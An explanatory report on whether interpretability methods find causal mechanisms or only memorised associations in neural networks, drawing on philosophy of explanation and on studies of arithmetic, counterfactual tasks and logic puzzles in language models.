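# Do interpretability methods reveal causal mechanisms or only memorised associations?

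## What is being asked, and the basic terms

Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Researchers record the numbers that the network computes, look for patterns in them, and sometimes intervene by changing them to see how the output changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reserves the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work that studies a network's internals and supports its causal claims with interventions. How much such work reveals is disputed. A network that gets a sum right may have learned to add or may have memorised that sum, and a pattern inside it that accompanies right answers may play no part in producing them.

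Two small computer programs show the difficulty. Both add any two numbers from 00 to 99 without error. One looks up each answer in a table of all 10,000 sums. A lookup table like this stores the answer for each input separately, with no step shared between cases. The other program adds the units, then the tens, carrying a one when the units come to ten or more.

Someone who can only type in sums and read the answers can't tell which program is which, because both give the same answers to all 10,000 questions. Sums with a carry don't help, since the table stores those answers too. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a table large enough to hold a conversation, and the same difficulty arises there. A question from outside the range would help here (the table has no cell for 345 + 678, while the column method only needs a third column), but this test is harder to apply to a large network because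 nobody has a full list of what it might have stored. Barez and colleagues point out that two real models can also behave identically on every input while running very different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut.

Researchers have found evidence of the column program in small networks. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, studied small networks that add and found that their two layers divide the work. The first mostly adds digits in the same position, and the second works out which positions need a carried one and then adds it. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes 46 small networks, many of them more than 99.999% accurate, and gives causal evidence that they use an exact left-to-right method for carrying.

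### Two questions

This report's topic contains two questions that are easy to confuse. One is about the method of study: has it found what causes the output, or only something that correlates with it? Suppose the column program also writes every carry to a log file that no other part of the program opens. A researcher who finds the log can use it to predict without error which sums involve a carry, but deleting the log changes no answers.

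The other question is whether the model applies a general procedure or reproduces stored cases. Proof of causation does not settle this, because a lookup table also causes its outputs. If someone changes the table's entry for 37 + 48 from 85 to 12, the program outputs 12. This shows very clearly that the entry causes the output, even though the entry is just one stored sum.

The programs do differ in how many answers a change affects. Editing that cell alters one of the 10,000 answers. Switching off the carry from the units column in the other program turns 85 into 75, and all other sums that need that carry also come out ten too low. Of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, 45 add up to ten or more and so produce a carry. Each pair occurs in 100 sums, so the change makes 4,500 answers wrong.

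A method of analysis can also give the wrong answer to the question about the model. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) includes a memoriser built for addition modulo 113, in which totals start again from zero at 113, as hours do at twelve. The memoriser stores 3,830 of the 12,769 possible sums and outputs only zeros for the other 8,939, so its accuracy on those can be no better than chance, about 0.9%. The researchers then put its outputs through a filter that they also use on trained networks. The filter averages the outputs for all pairs of numbers with the same total. Accuracy rose to 100% because the filter had the arithmetic built into it, although the memoriser still contained only stored sums.

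### Between the table and the algorithm

Developers make a network by adjusting it until its outputs fit a large set of examples, called the training data. They then check it on examples they held back, called the test data. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) defines memorisation as the rote storage of specific training data. In this report, a memorised association is a stored link between particular inputs and outputs that does not extend to cases unlike those in the training data.

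This leads to the common convention that good performance on tasks that were in the training data is a sign of memory, and good performance on unfamiliar tasks is a sign of generalisation. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) states this convention and reports that every language model it tested played worse as the positions moved away from well-documented ones. Success on unfamiliar cases does rule out a pure table, but success on familiar ones is weak evidence of memory, since the column program gets those right too.

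A program that adds without a table need not use a full algorithm. A third program could combine heuristics, which are rough rules that each cover a class of inputs broader than one memorised case but narrower than the whole task. For 43 + 44, one rule is that two numbers in the forties add up to something between 80 and 98. A second uses the last digits to narrow the answer to 87 or 97. A third, that two numbers below 45 add up to less than 90, leaves only 87. The rule about the forties applies to 100 of the 10,000 sums, which is more than a single table cell covers but fewer than the carry does.

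Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found something much like the third program in four language models. Using causal methods, they concluded that the models do arithmetic with "neither robust algorithms nor memorization", so a successful causal analysis need not reveal a textbook procedure.

Some researchers reject a sharp division between memorisation and generalisation. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), on models that write computer code, concludes that the two form a spectrum, and *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* notes that a model that generalises broadly can still contain pockets of memorised material. This is probably right about whole models, but the distinction is easier to draw for a single answer, where one can still ask how many other answers depend on the same internal step.

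### The parts of a network

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. An activation is any number or list of numbers that part of a network computes while processing an input. The computation passes through a series of layers, each containing two blocks in a standard transformer.

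The attention block consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. For each position, a head calculates how much weight to give to other positions, then copies over a weighted mixture of the information there. The second block, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), consists of neurons and processes each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple function (the original transformer used one that turns negative values into zero). It then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by the result and adds them to the block's output. A "component" is any part that researchers can study or alter separately, whether a neuron, a head or a whole layer.

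Each block adds its output to the list of numbers for a position, and the earlier contents stay in the sum. If h₀ is the list at the start, a₁ and a₂ are the outputs of the attention blocks in the first two layers, and m₁ and m₂ are the outputs of the MLPs, then after two layers the list is

h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

apart from some rescaling. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and they speak of components reading from it and writing to it. The sum is convenient for experiments, because one can remove a single term, or swap in the same term from a different input, and let the rest of the computation run. The terms are not independent, though. The network computes m₂ from a sum that already includes a₁, so removing a₁ changes m₂ as well.

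After the last layer, the network converts the list at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the one the network rates most likely to come next. Nikankin and colleagues traced the prompt "226 − 68 =" through Llama3-8B, a language model from Meta. A few attention heads carry information about the numbers and the minus sign to the final position, and MLPs in the second half of the network then raise the logit of 158. One neuron in layer 24 is strongly active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range.

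### Pearl's three levels

For the question about the method, the usual framework comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three levels:

- Association is a matter of seeing. What does a symptom tell a doctor about a disease? In symbols this is P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x happens to hold.
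- Intervention is a matter of doing. If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? This is P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when someone makes x hold.
- Counterfactuals are a matter of imagining. Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? This is P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability that y would have followed from x, given that x′ and y′ are what actually happened.

Someone who can answer questions at a higher level can answer those below it, but the reverse does not hold. A shop's sales records do not show what would happen if the shop doubled its prices, because customers would react to the change. A drug trial does not show how a particular treated patient would have done without the drug, because nobody can go back and withhold it. Bareinboim and colleagues later proved a theorem about this, which *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates. Among all possible causal models, those in which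 the answers at a lower level determine the answers at a higher one form a set of measure zero, so in practice lower-level answers are almost never enough.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the levels to interpretability in *Position*, using the example of a language model that refuses some requests and complies with others.

| Level | Question about refusal | What the evidence supports | What it does not support |
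|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go along with refusing? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does replacing those activations change how often the model refuses? | A change here alters refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) |
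| Counterfactual | For one prompt that did get around them, what change would have led to a refusal? | On this run, that change would have led to a refusal | The same holds for other prompts, unless a causal model of the system backs it up |

Evidence of association usually comes from a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. Suppose a probe predicts refusals well from one layer's activations. An earlier layer might detect something else, such as the mention of a weapon, that affects both those activations and the refusal. The probe would then predict refusals just as well even if the activations it reads played no part in causing them.

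An intervention can reveal that a network doesn't use the information in an activation, because overwriting that activation changes nothing. But when an intervention does change the output, it doesn't show that the place where it was made is the only one that matters. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) give an example in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, using a network that classifies sounds. While the network processed a recording of rain, they replaced the output of the first layer's MLP with its output for a vacuum cleaner. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network changed its answer. The same swap in either the second or the third layer also changed the answer. Refusal is a similar case. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found eleven distinct directions in a model's activations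 that had nearly the same effect on how often it refused.

Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims about language models unverifiable without further controls, while *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) treats a network as a deterministic causal model in which researchers can carry out the steps a counterfactual requires. For the adding table, though, the counterfactual is easy to determine. If the cell for 37 + 48 had held 12, the program would have answered 12 to that question. So even a system that has only stored its answers can support counterfactual claims, the top level of Pearl's scheme.

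Published claims may often be a level or two stronger than their evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their methods allowed. They judged a claim's strength largely by its verbs, such as "encodes" and "mediates", which many researchers use loosely, so the figure is better evidence of loose wording than of wrong findings. Because of this loose usage, they call the gaps between claims and methods "potential".

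## What philosophers count as a mechanism and an explanation

Whether a researcher has found "the refusal mechanism" depends partly on what a mechanism is and what it would explain. Philosophers of science have argued over both questions for decades, mostly using examples from physics and biology.

Much of the debate about explanation began with Carl Hempel, who held that we explain an event by deducing it from a law and the circumstances. Wesley Salmon gave a counterexample. All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant, and Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so Jones fails to get pregnant. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the pills are not the reason Jones fails to get pregnant.

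### Explanation as answering "what if"

Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, argues that the deduction fails to explain because it leaves out that Jones still would not have become pregnant if he had stopped taking the pills. On Woodward's account, to explain something is to say how it would have differed if other things had been different. Heating a gas in a sealed, rigid container raises its pressure. The gas law PV = nRT explains the new pressure because it also gives the pressure the gas would have at another temperature (T) or in another volume (V).

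Woodward built this into a theory of causation in a 2003 book, *Making Things Happen*. X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. "Intervention" has a strict sense here. Suppose that someone uses I to change X, in order to test the claim that X affects Y. Then I is an intervention if it meets four conditions:

- I changes X, and the change in X is due entirely to I.
- According to the claim, this change in X should change Y.
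- I changes Y, if at all, only through X.
- I is not correlated with other causes of Y, apart from those on the route from I through X to Y.

A drug trial violates the third condition if patients recover because being treated makes them hopeful, and the fourth if the treated patients were healthier to begin with. Woodward's other example is a barometer, whose reading correlates with storms because air pressure affects both. If someone fixes the dial at randomly chosen readings, the correlation disappears. The log file in the column program is like the barometer, because changing it doesn't change the sums.

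This definition of an intervention looks circular because it uses causal terms. Woodward replies that it relies only on other causal relations, such as the one between I and X, not the one being tested. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Making Things Happen* accepts this reply if the theory is about how to test causal claims, but not if it is about what they mean. Experiments on networks need only a theory of how to test them.

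Woodward calls a generalisation "invariant" if it continues to hold under interventions on its own variables. An invariant generalisation can have exceptions, and it can hold over a small or large range. Staying true when unrelated conditions change is not enough. "All the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 are dimes" would have stayed true wherever Mars had been that day, but putting a penny in the pocket would not have turned it into a dime. Similarly, a pattern in a network could survive many irrelevant changes to the prompt without being invariant.

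Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, use the range of invariance to judge how deep an explanation is. A formula that predicts a plant's height from its water and fertiliser explains a little. A theory of the plant's physiology would explain more, because it should still hold where the formula fails. Hitchcock and Woodward list seven ways one generalization can be more invariant than another, and think the most fundamental may be turning a background condition into a variable. For example, Galileo's law of falling bodies works near the Earth's surface. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius as variables, so they can also be used to calculate how long the fall would take on Mars.

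Both adding programs answer 85 to 37 + 48. In both, the output is the sum of the inputs for any two numbers from 00 to 99, so intervening on the inputs does not distinguish the programs. Inside the table program, the output is whatever the cell for that pair contains. This rule is also invariant, since it holds for every cell and for any number placed there. So on Woodward's account, the contents of the cell explain the table program's answer.

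But this explanation lets us answer few questions about addition. We can't work out what the table program would print if it stopped carrying, because it never carries. To make it add in base eight, someone would have to refill the cells one by one. In the column program, we can make each column carry at eight instead of ten and work out every new answer from that single change (for numbers written with the digits 0 to 7). For the table, the reason that 85 is the *right* answer lies outside the program, with whoever filled in the cell.

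An incomplete table does worse. Hitchcock and Woodward construct a false version of Galileo's law by adding a term that equals zero at a few chosen heights:

h + (h − h₀)(h − h₁)…(h − hₙ) = at²

Here h is the height, t is the time of the fall and a is a constant. The formula is correct at h₀, h₁ and so on, and wrong between them. They compare it to a broken watch, which is right twice a day, and conclude that the formula explains nothing. A relationship explains only if it holds throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values. The memoriser that stored 3,830 of 12,769 sums fails this requirement. If its stored sums are scattered at random, changing one of the two numbers in a stored sum leads to a wrong answer about seven times in ten, so "it adds" does not explain even the answers it gets right.

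### Parts that work together

*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) starts from biology, where explaining something usually means describing its mechanism. It defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. For example, one nerve cell signals to another by releasing molecules, which drift across a gap, bind to receptors and change the voltage of the receiving cell. The entities need the right structure and position, and the activities need the right order, rate and duration. In a diagram such as A → B → C, the arrows represent activities, which are much of the explanation, so the explanation has a gap if nobody can say what activity an arrow stands for.

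This is a stricter demand than Woodward's. A drug trial can answer a what-if question by showing that a drug causes recovery, without revealing how the drug works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes a long dispute over how much detail an explanation needs. The Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse gave a role to channels that open and close in the cell membrane, but did not specify the molecular machinery that opens them. Carl Craver therefore calls it a sketch of a mechanism. Critics reply that leaving out detail can make an explanation better.

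The column program clearly has a mechanism for adding. It has parts (digits, columns, a carry) and operations (add, compare with ten, carry), and their order matters, because if the program added the tens before the units, the carry would arrive too late. The table is a less obvious case. It has a mechanism for looking up answers, in which the program finds the row, finds the column and prints the entry. But the table's cells don't work together. The program would still answer 85 to 37 + 48 if someone deleted the other 9,999 cells, so I would hardly call this a mechanism for addition.

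In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability researchers seek this kind of mechanistic explanation. They also warn against assuming that each network has one true division into parts. A biologist can treat a neuron's firing as a single step or study the ion channels that produce it, and neither level is more real than the other. But the choice of parts needs limits, because with too few, a researcher could interpret any system as running almost any program.

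### Which parts belong to the mechanism

A light touch on the head makes the roundworm *C. elegans* back away, but only some of what is happening inside the worm at that moment contributes. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability. A component belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if it is part of the system, some change to the component changes the behaviour, and some change to the behaviour changes the component. If experimenters remove ALML, one of the worm's touch-sensing neurons, the worm fails to back away, and if they tap the worm's head so that it backs away, ALML fires.

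The carry in the column program passes the mutual manipulability test, because switching it off changes the answer and replacing 31 + 42 with 37 + 48 turns it on. The log file passes only half the test, because changing the sum changes the log but changing the log doesn't affect the sum. Reading a network's activations while varying its input tests only the half that the log passes. The table's cell for 37 + 48 passes both halves for that one sum. Mutual manipulability can therefore identify working parts, but it can't distinguish a stored answer from a calculated one.

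Critics argued that the test makes no sense by its own standards, a problem restated in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025). Craver required ideal interventions in Woodward's sense, so an intervention on the whole behaviour may affect a part only through that behaviour. But the worm's reversal consists of what its parts do, so anything that alters the reversal also alters some parts directly, which breaks Woodward's third condition. A related worry concerns causation between a whole and its own parts. David Lewis observed that speaking a whole sentence does not cause the speaking of its first half.

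The reply came in 2021 from Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*. They stop treating the behaviour as a thing to intervene on, and treat it as a process that runs from an input (the tap) to an output (the reversal). The test then consists of three ordinary causal experiments:

- Supply the input while blocking the component, and see whether the output changes or fails to occur.
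- Stimulate the component directly, and see whether the output follows.
- Supply the input, and check that the component becomes active when the output occurs.

Craver and colleagues add a matching condition, that the component's activity in the experiments must be of the same kind, and in the same range, as the activity the natural input produces. Extreme stimulation can kill the ALML neuron, but brushing the worm's head with a hair never will, so killing the neuron this way doesn't show how the worm responds to touch. If a component meets all the conditions, it lies causally between input and output, and for Craver and colleagues that is what it means to be part of the mechanism.

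Passing the test is enough to show that something is part of a mechanism, but some real parts fail it. Removing one of a person's two kidneys may have no visible effect on the blood, because the other kidney compensates. A bicycle won't go without its bottom bracket, which holds the axle between the pedals, but nobody can make the bicycle move by stimulating the bracket.

Baumgartner and Casini object that the new test never shows that something is not a part, which was half the purpose of the old one. They add that it turns the relation between part and whole into plain cause and effect. *Rethinking interlevel experiments (2026)* agrees that only cause and effect remains, but regards this as compatible with good mechanistic science. I think the loss is small for networks, because a researcher usually wants to know whether an activation lies on the causal path from prompt to answer, and the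 2021 test addresses that. The matching condition and the kidney example matter more, because researchers can push activations to values that no ordinary input produces, and a network may have a spare component that takes over when they switch one off.

### Explanation as unification

Philosophers in another tradition judge an explanation by how much it lets us derive, and from how little. Siegel, who holds that explaining and understanding are separate achievements, recalls in *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility* that Michael Friedman asked in 1974 what about scientific explanations gives us understanding of the world. Friedman answered that a good explanation reduces the number of independent facts we have to accept. The kinetic theory of gases, for instance, derives several separate gas laws from the mechanics of molecules. Philip Kitcher, in papers from 1981 onwards,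 moved the emphasis to patterns of argument. On his account, science explains by deriving many facts with the same few patterns.

The table contains 10,000 separate facts, while the column program needs only the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying. For numbers up to 999, the table would need a million entries, but the column program would work unchanged. Its 100 sums might themselves be stored in a small table, as they are for people who memorised them at school. So a procedure can contain memorised parts and still be general, because it reuses those parts for every longer sum.

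Hitchcock and Woodward think unification captures the wrong kind of generality. The faint microwave radiation left over from the Big Bang is about 3 degrees above absolute zero in every region of space. That fact applies everywhere and is used in many derivations, but it contains no information about what would change if something else did. They also imagine one neural circuit found in animals from snails to humans, and another found in a single species of snail. An explanation of the widespread circuit isn't deeper just because more animals have it.

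Their other objection is to how Kitcher handles the case of Mr Jones. He rejects the birth control explanation because a rival that cites Jones's sex belongs to a more unified set of explanations. But if being less unified than a rival disqualifies an explanation, Galileo's law stopped explaining anything once Newton's laws were available. Kitcher could instead allow that less unified explanations still explain a little, but then the pills would also explain a little of why Jones didn't get pregnant.

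Some philosophers defend the view that explanation is unification. The Notre Dame review gives the example of pairs of quantum particles whose measurement results are correlated, even though changing one result isn't a way to change the other. On Woodward's theory this correlation has no causal explanation, but on Kitcher's view its derivation from quantum theory is one.

A researcher who counts patterns in a network has to count the ones the network uses, and a short description of the network's answers doesn't reveal them. For example, "it adds" perfectly unifies the outputs of the complete table but doesn't describe anything inside it.

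### Block's conversation table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the character of the information processing behind it. Two systems could therefore be alike in everything they do and would do, even if only one of them were intelligent.

Block's example is a machine that takes the Turing test, in which a judge converses by typing and tries to tell computer from human. A judge can type only so many characters in an hour-long test, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Block imagines programmers who go through all of them and write down a sensible reply at each point, perhaps the reply that a certain Aunt Bertha would give. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the reply listed there. It would pass, but the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. Writing on a discussion forum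 as NedBlock (2010), he stressed that the programmers prepare a response to every sequence of letters and spaces that a judge *could* type, so asking surprising questions doesn't help the judge.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects the argument, claiming that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Most replies, though, concern the machine's size, which is easy to estimate. With 26 letters and a space, a message of *n* characters can take 27ⁿ forms. For 56 characters, the length of a short question, that is about 10⁸⁰, a common estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

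Most of those strings are gibberish, which a judge may type, but suppose the programmers leave them out. Claude Shannon estimated from experiments that ordinary English carries roughly one bit of information per character, which suggests about 2ⁿ plausible messages of *n* characters. That number reaches 10⁸⁰ at 266 characters, which a judge typing 40 words a minute would produce in little more than a minute. If the judge types for half of the hour, producing about 7,200 characters, the table needs around 10²¹⁶⁷ entries.

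Shieber (2014), in *There can be no Turing-Test--passing memorizing machines*, calculates the longest Turing Test that a memorising machine could pass, given the age of the universe, and then lowers that limit to account for communication time. In his blog post *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he calls the possibility of memorised behaviour the best argument against such tests and presents the paper as his answer.

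I don't think this saves behavioural tests as a definition of intelligence. Block was attacking the idea that intelligence simply *is* the capacity to converse sensibly, and a possible machine is enough to refute it, even one too large for our universe. But it does make the tests stronger evidence of intelligence. A physical machine that passes a long, open conversation test can't be a pure lookup table, so some of its internal steps must serve more than one case.

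How much correct answers show depends on the range of questions. Any phone can store a table of 10,000 sums or the answer key to a fixed set of exam questions. But there are about 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far too many for any present network to store one by one. A network that correctly adds randomly chosen ten-digit numbers must therefore be doing something other than recalling stored sums, though this doesn't show whether it uses column addition or a large collection of heuristics.

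### Four criteria, and where they conflict

These accounts yield four things to look for in a claimed mechanism. The two adding programs differ on each:

| Criterion | What to ask | Table | Column program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal role | What changes when someone changes the part? | One answer per cell | 4,500 answers for the units carry |
| Range of invariance | Over which changes does the account still predict the output? | New cell contents, and pairs from 00 to 99 | Those pairs, longer numbers with extra columns, and altered carrying rules |
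| Organisation | Do the parts depend on one another's work? | No | Yes, and in a fixed order |
| Economy | How many separate facts does it need? | 10,000 | 100 digit sums and a carrying rule |

Real networks are seldom this simple, and the accounts then disagree. Woodward can accept an explanation that relates input to output without describing the steps between them, which a mechanist would call incomplete. A mechanist like Craver wants more of the relevant detail, but this conflicts with economy, since a full list of a network's billions of numbers would include every detail without unifying any of them.

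The language models that Nikankin and colleagues studied are a hard case. Each of their heuristics applies to a range of sums, so on Woodward's account each explains something, though not very deeply. A mechanist would look at how the heuristics combine. Many heuristics that each add a little support for the same answer are less organised than a procedure in which a carry must be ready before the next digit is computed. Someone who follows Kitcher would see little improvement on a lookup table if there were enough unrelated heuristics.

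## Tests that change the question put to the model

A researcher who can't see inside a model can still look for a general procedure by changing the question in a way that a procedure would handle but a stored answer would not, then comparing the scores. Switching the two adding programs to base eight was one such change. A similar test for language models uses base nine, in which 37 + 48 is 86 (seven and eight make fifteen, which is one nine with six left over).

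### Changing the rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, applied this idea to GPT-4 and three other language models of the time. They took eleven kinds of task and changed a rule in each, trying to keep the method of solution the same. They call the changed versions "counterfactual tasks", though on Pearl's levels these are interventions, since the researcher sets the rule and watches the score. These are some of GPT-4's results when the prompt told it to think step by step:

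| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | Usual score | Changed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 9 | 98% | 39% |
| Work out what a program does | Lists count from 0 | Lists count from 1 | 74% | 25% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Normal starting position | Knights and bishops swapped | 88% | 54% |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises fit common sense | Premises contradict it | 99% | 83% |

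Guessing would score 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 did little better than chance once the pieces had moved.

Wu and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's scores dropped because it had misread the new rules. They added much easier questions that depend on the same rules, such as which number comes next in base nine. GPT-4 answered 90% of those correctly, and it always gave the correct starting squares for the swapped chess pieces. Misreading the rules therefore explains only a small part of the drop.

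Scores also depended on how common the rule was. Without step-by-step working, GPT-4 scored 82% in base 8 and 63% in base 16, both of which programmers use, but only 23% in base 9 and 38% in base 11. A column-by-column procedure that adjusted the carry to the base would do about equally well in all four.

Difficulty is another possible cause of the drop. Base-nine sums have slightly more digits on average, and Wu and colleagues concede that there may be no objective way to say whether they are harder. In Woodward's terms, switching to base nine is a flawed intervention on familiarity if it also lowers the score by making the sums harder. People would probably slow down in base nine too, although Wu and colleagues expect them to manage given enough time.

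GPT-4's first scores may also understate how general its procedure was. Its accuracy in base nine rose from 39% to 88% when the prompt included sixteen worked examples. Sixteen examples can't supply the answers to thousands of different sums, so GPT-4 must have applied something that carries over from one sum to another. Wu and colleagues emphasise the remaining gap, but they too conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

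### Changing names and numbers

A milder test keeps the rules and changes only the details. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) started from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths word problems. These problems are public, so a model may have trained on them and their answers. The researchers turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each. A model that has learned how to solve a problem should solve the new versions about as often as the original.

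Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, most of which did worse on the new versions of the problems. Google's Gemma2-9B fell from 87% to 79%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o fell only from 95.0% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Adding steps to the problems lowered most models' scores further, but o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, stayed between 92% and 96% throughout. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesise that language models do not reason logically but try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

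The ICLR blogpost *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* soon criticised the study by Mirzadeh and colleagues as an example of how a lack of statistical rigour leads to overconfidence. The study treated a model's score on the 100 original problems as exact, although that score also comes from a sample. Chance alone can easily move a score of 87% on 100 questions by six points in either direction. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that extensive statistical testing would add little to their paper, but accepted that the results are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

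Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the models. Their analysis does not treat the 50 versions of a problem as independent, because if one version is hard for a model, the others probably are too. Under this analysis, only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change.

They also found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals, even though Mirzadeh and colleagues had meant to match them. When they accounted for this, the effect disappeared in half of the eight. A model can choose the right steps and still make a mistake multiplying two long numbers, and that mistake is not evidence for or against its having memorised the problem.

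The format of the prompt mattered as well. Długosz and colleagues tried four other formats, two that reworded or restructured the worked examples and two that told the model to write a short program to do the arithmetic. For five of the eight models, the gap was no longer statistically significant in any of the four, though 100 templates are too few to rule out a small one. Still, it is hard to attribute the gap to memorised problems when it depends so much on how the examples are worded.

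### Adding a clause that changes nothing

Mirzadeh and colleagues drew the most attention with another version of the test, which added a detail with no bearing on the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but Llama3-8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Details like this cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 95% to 63% and o1-preview's from 93% to 77%. The accuracy of Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini fell from 81% to 18%.

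A stored pattern could produce this error. If most training problems of the form "but five of them were..." call for a subtraction, a model that matches the form will subtract. Under this explanation, adding eight solved versions of the same problem to the prompt, without the extra detail, should help little. They did help little for the models in the main comparison.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a March 2026 rerun with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 problems. Accuracy initially fell about as much as in 2024, but many of the new clauses affected the answer or at least were ambiguous. One stated that a review had changed three of a basketball player's baskets from three-pointers to two-pointers, which could well change his point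 total. Another model, GPT-5.5, judged only 117 of the clauses irrelevant. On those, accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points for any of the three models, too little to distinguish from chance.

GPT-4o was the strongest of the older models on the names-and-numbers test, and its drop disappeared too. This suggests that the clauses caused the drop more than the models' age did. But a language model chose which clauses to keep, and it may have kept the ones that language models find easy to ignore. Opus 4.6 also judged the clauses and kept three times as many, with the same result, but human judges would be a better check. Ambiguity also doesn't excuse every error, since few people would leave the small kiwis out of the count.

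### Memorising and learning at the same time

In all these studies, researchers had to guess what the models had seen in training. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, avoided this by training models on "knights and knaves" puzzles they made themselves. In these puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says "I am a knave and so is Bob", and Bob says "Ann is a knave". A knight couldn't call herself a knave, so Ann is a knave. Her statement is therefore false, so Bob must be a knight.

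Now change Ann's "and so is Bob" to "or Bob is". If Ann were a knave, her statement would be true, which is impossible, so she is a knight and Bob is the knave. The method is the same but both answers have flipped. A program can generate and solve any number of such puzzles, and for each one it can produce a variant with a different answer. Xie and colleagues used this to define a memorisation score:

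score = (puzzles solved − puzzles solved both before and after the change) / all puzzles

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles, and still solves 40 of those 90 after they are changed slightly, its score is (90 − 40)/100 = 0.5. A table of the original answers would score 1. A perfect reasoner and a model that solved nothing would both score 0, so the score means little without the model's accuracy.

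The researchers then fine-tuned two models on about a thousand puzzles of each size. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The models learned many of the training puzzles almost perfectly. On the hardest puzzles, which had eight characters, their memorisation scores reached about 0.5, which by this measure is a great deal of memorisation.

The models had also learned something general. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 eight-character puzzles, giving it only the final answers and no reasoning. It then solved 52% of new eight-character puzzles, up from almost none. Random guessing would succeed once in 256 attempts, and there are about 10²⁴ such puzzles, so stored answers can't account for this. The same model solved around 90% of puzzles with four or five characters, although its fine-tuning included no puzzles of those sizes.

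As Llama3-8B was trained, its memorisation score rose, even though it failed a smaller share of its solved puzzles after they were changed. This can happen because the model was also solving more puzzles. Suppose it solves 20 out of 100 puzzles and fails 16 of those after a change. The failure rate is 80%, but the score is 0.16 because it counts those 16 failures against all 100 puzzles. If the model later solves 90 and fails 54 of them after a change, the failure rate drops to 60% while the score rises to 0.54. The memorisation score can therefore rise even as the model generalises better.

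The models got almost everything wrong when the puzzle stated that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, a much larger effect than the other changes had. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models ignored the new definition because the word "knight" suggests honesty. A model that reasoned perfectly from the usual definition would also fail, so the result is poor evidence that the models had memorised the puzzles.

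Without fine-tuning, OpenAI's o1 solved 86% of new puzzles with eight characters and 67% of those with eighteen. No other off-the-shelf model solved more than 11% of the eight-character puzzles.

### Carrying a law over to a new task

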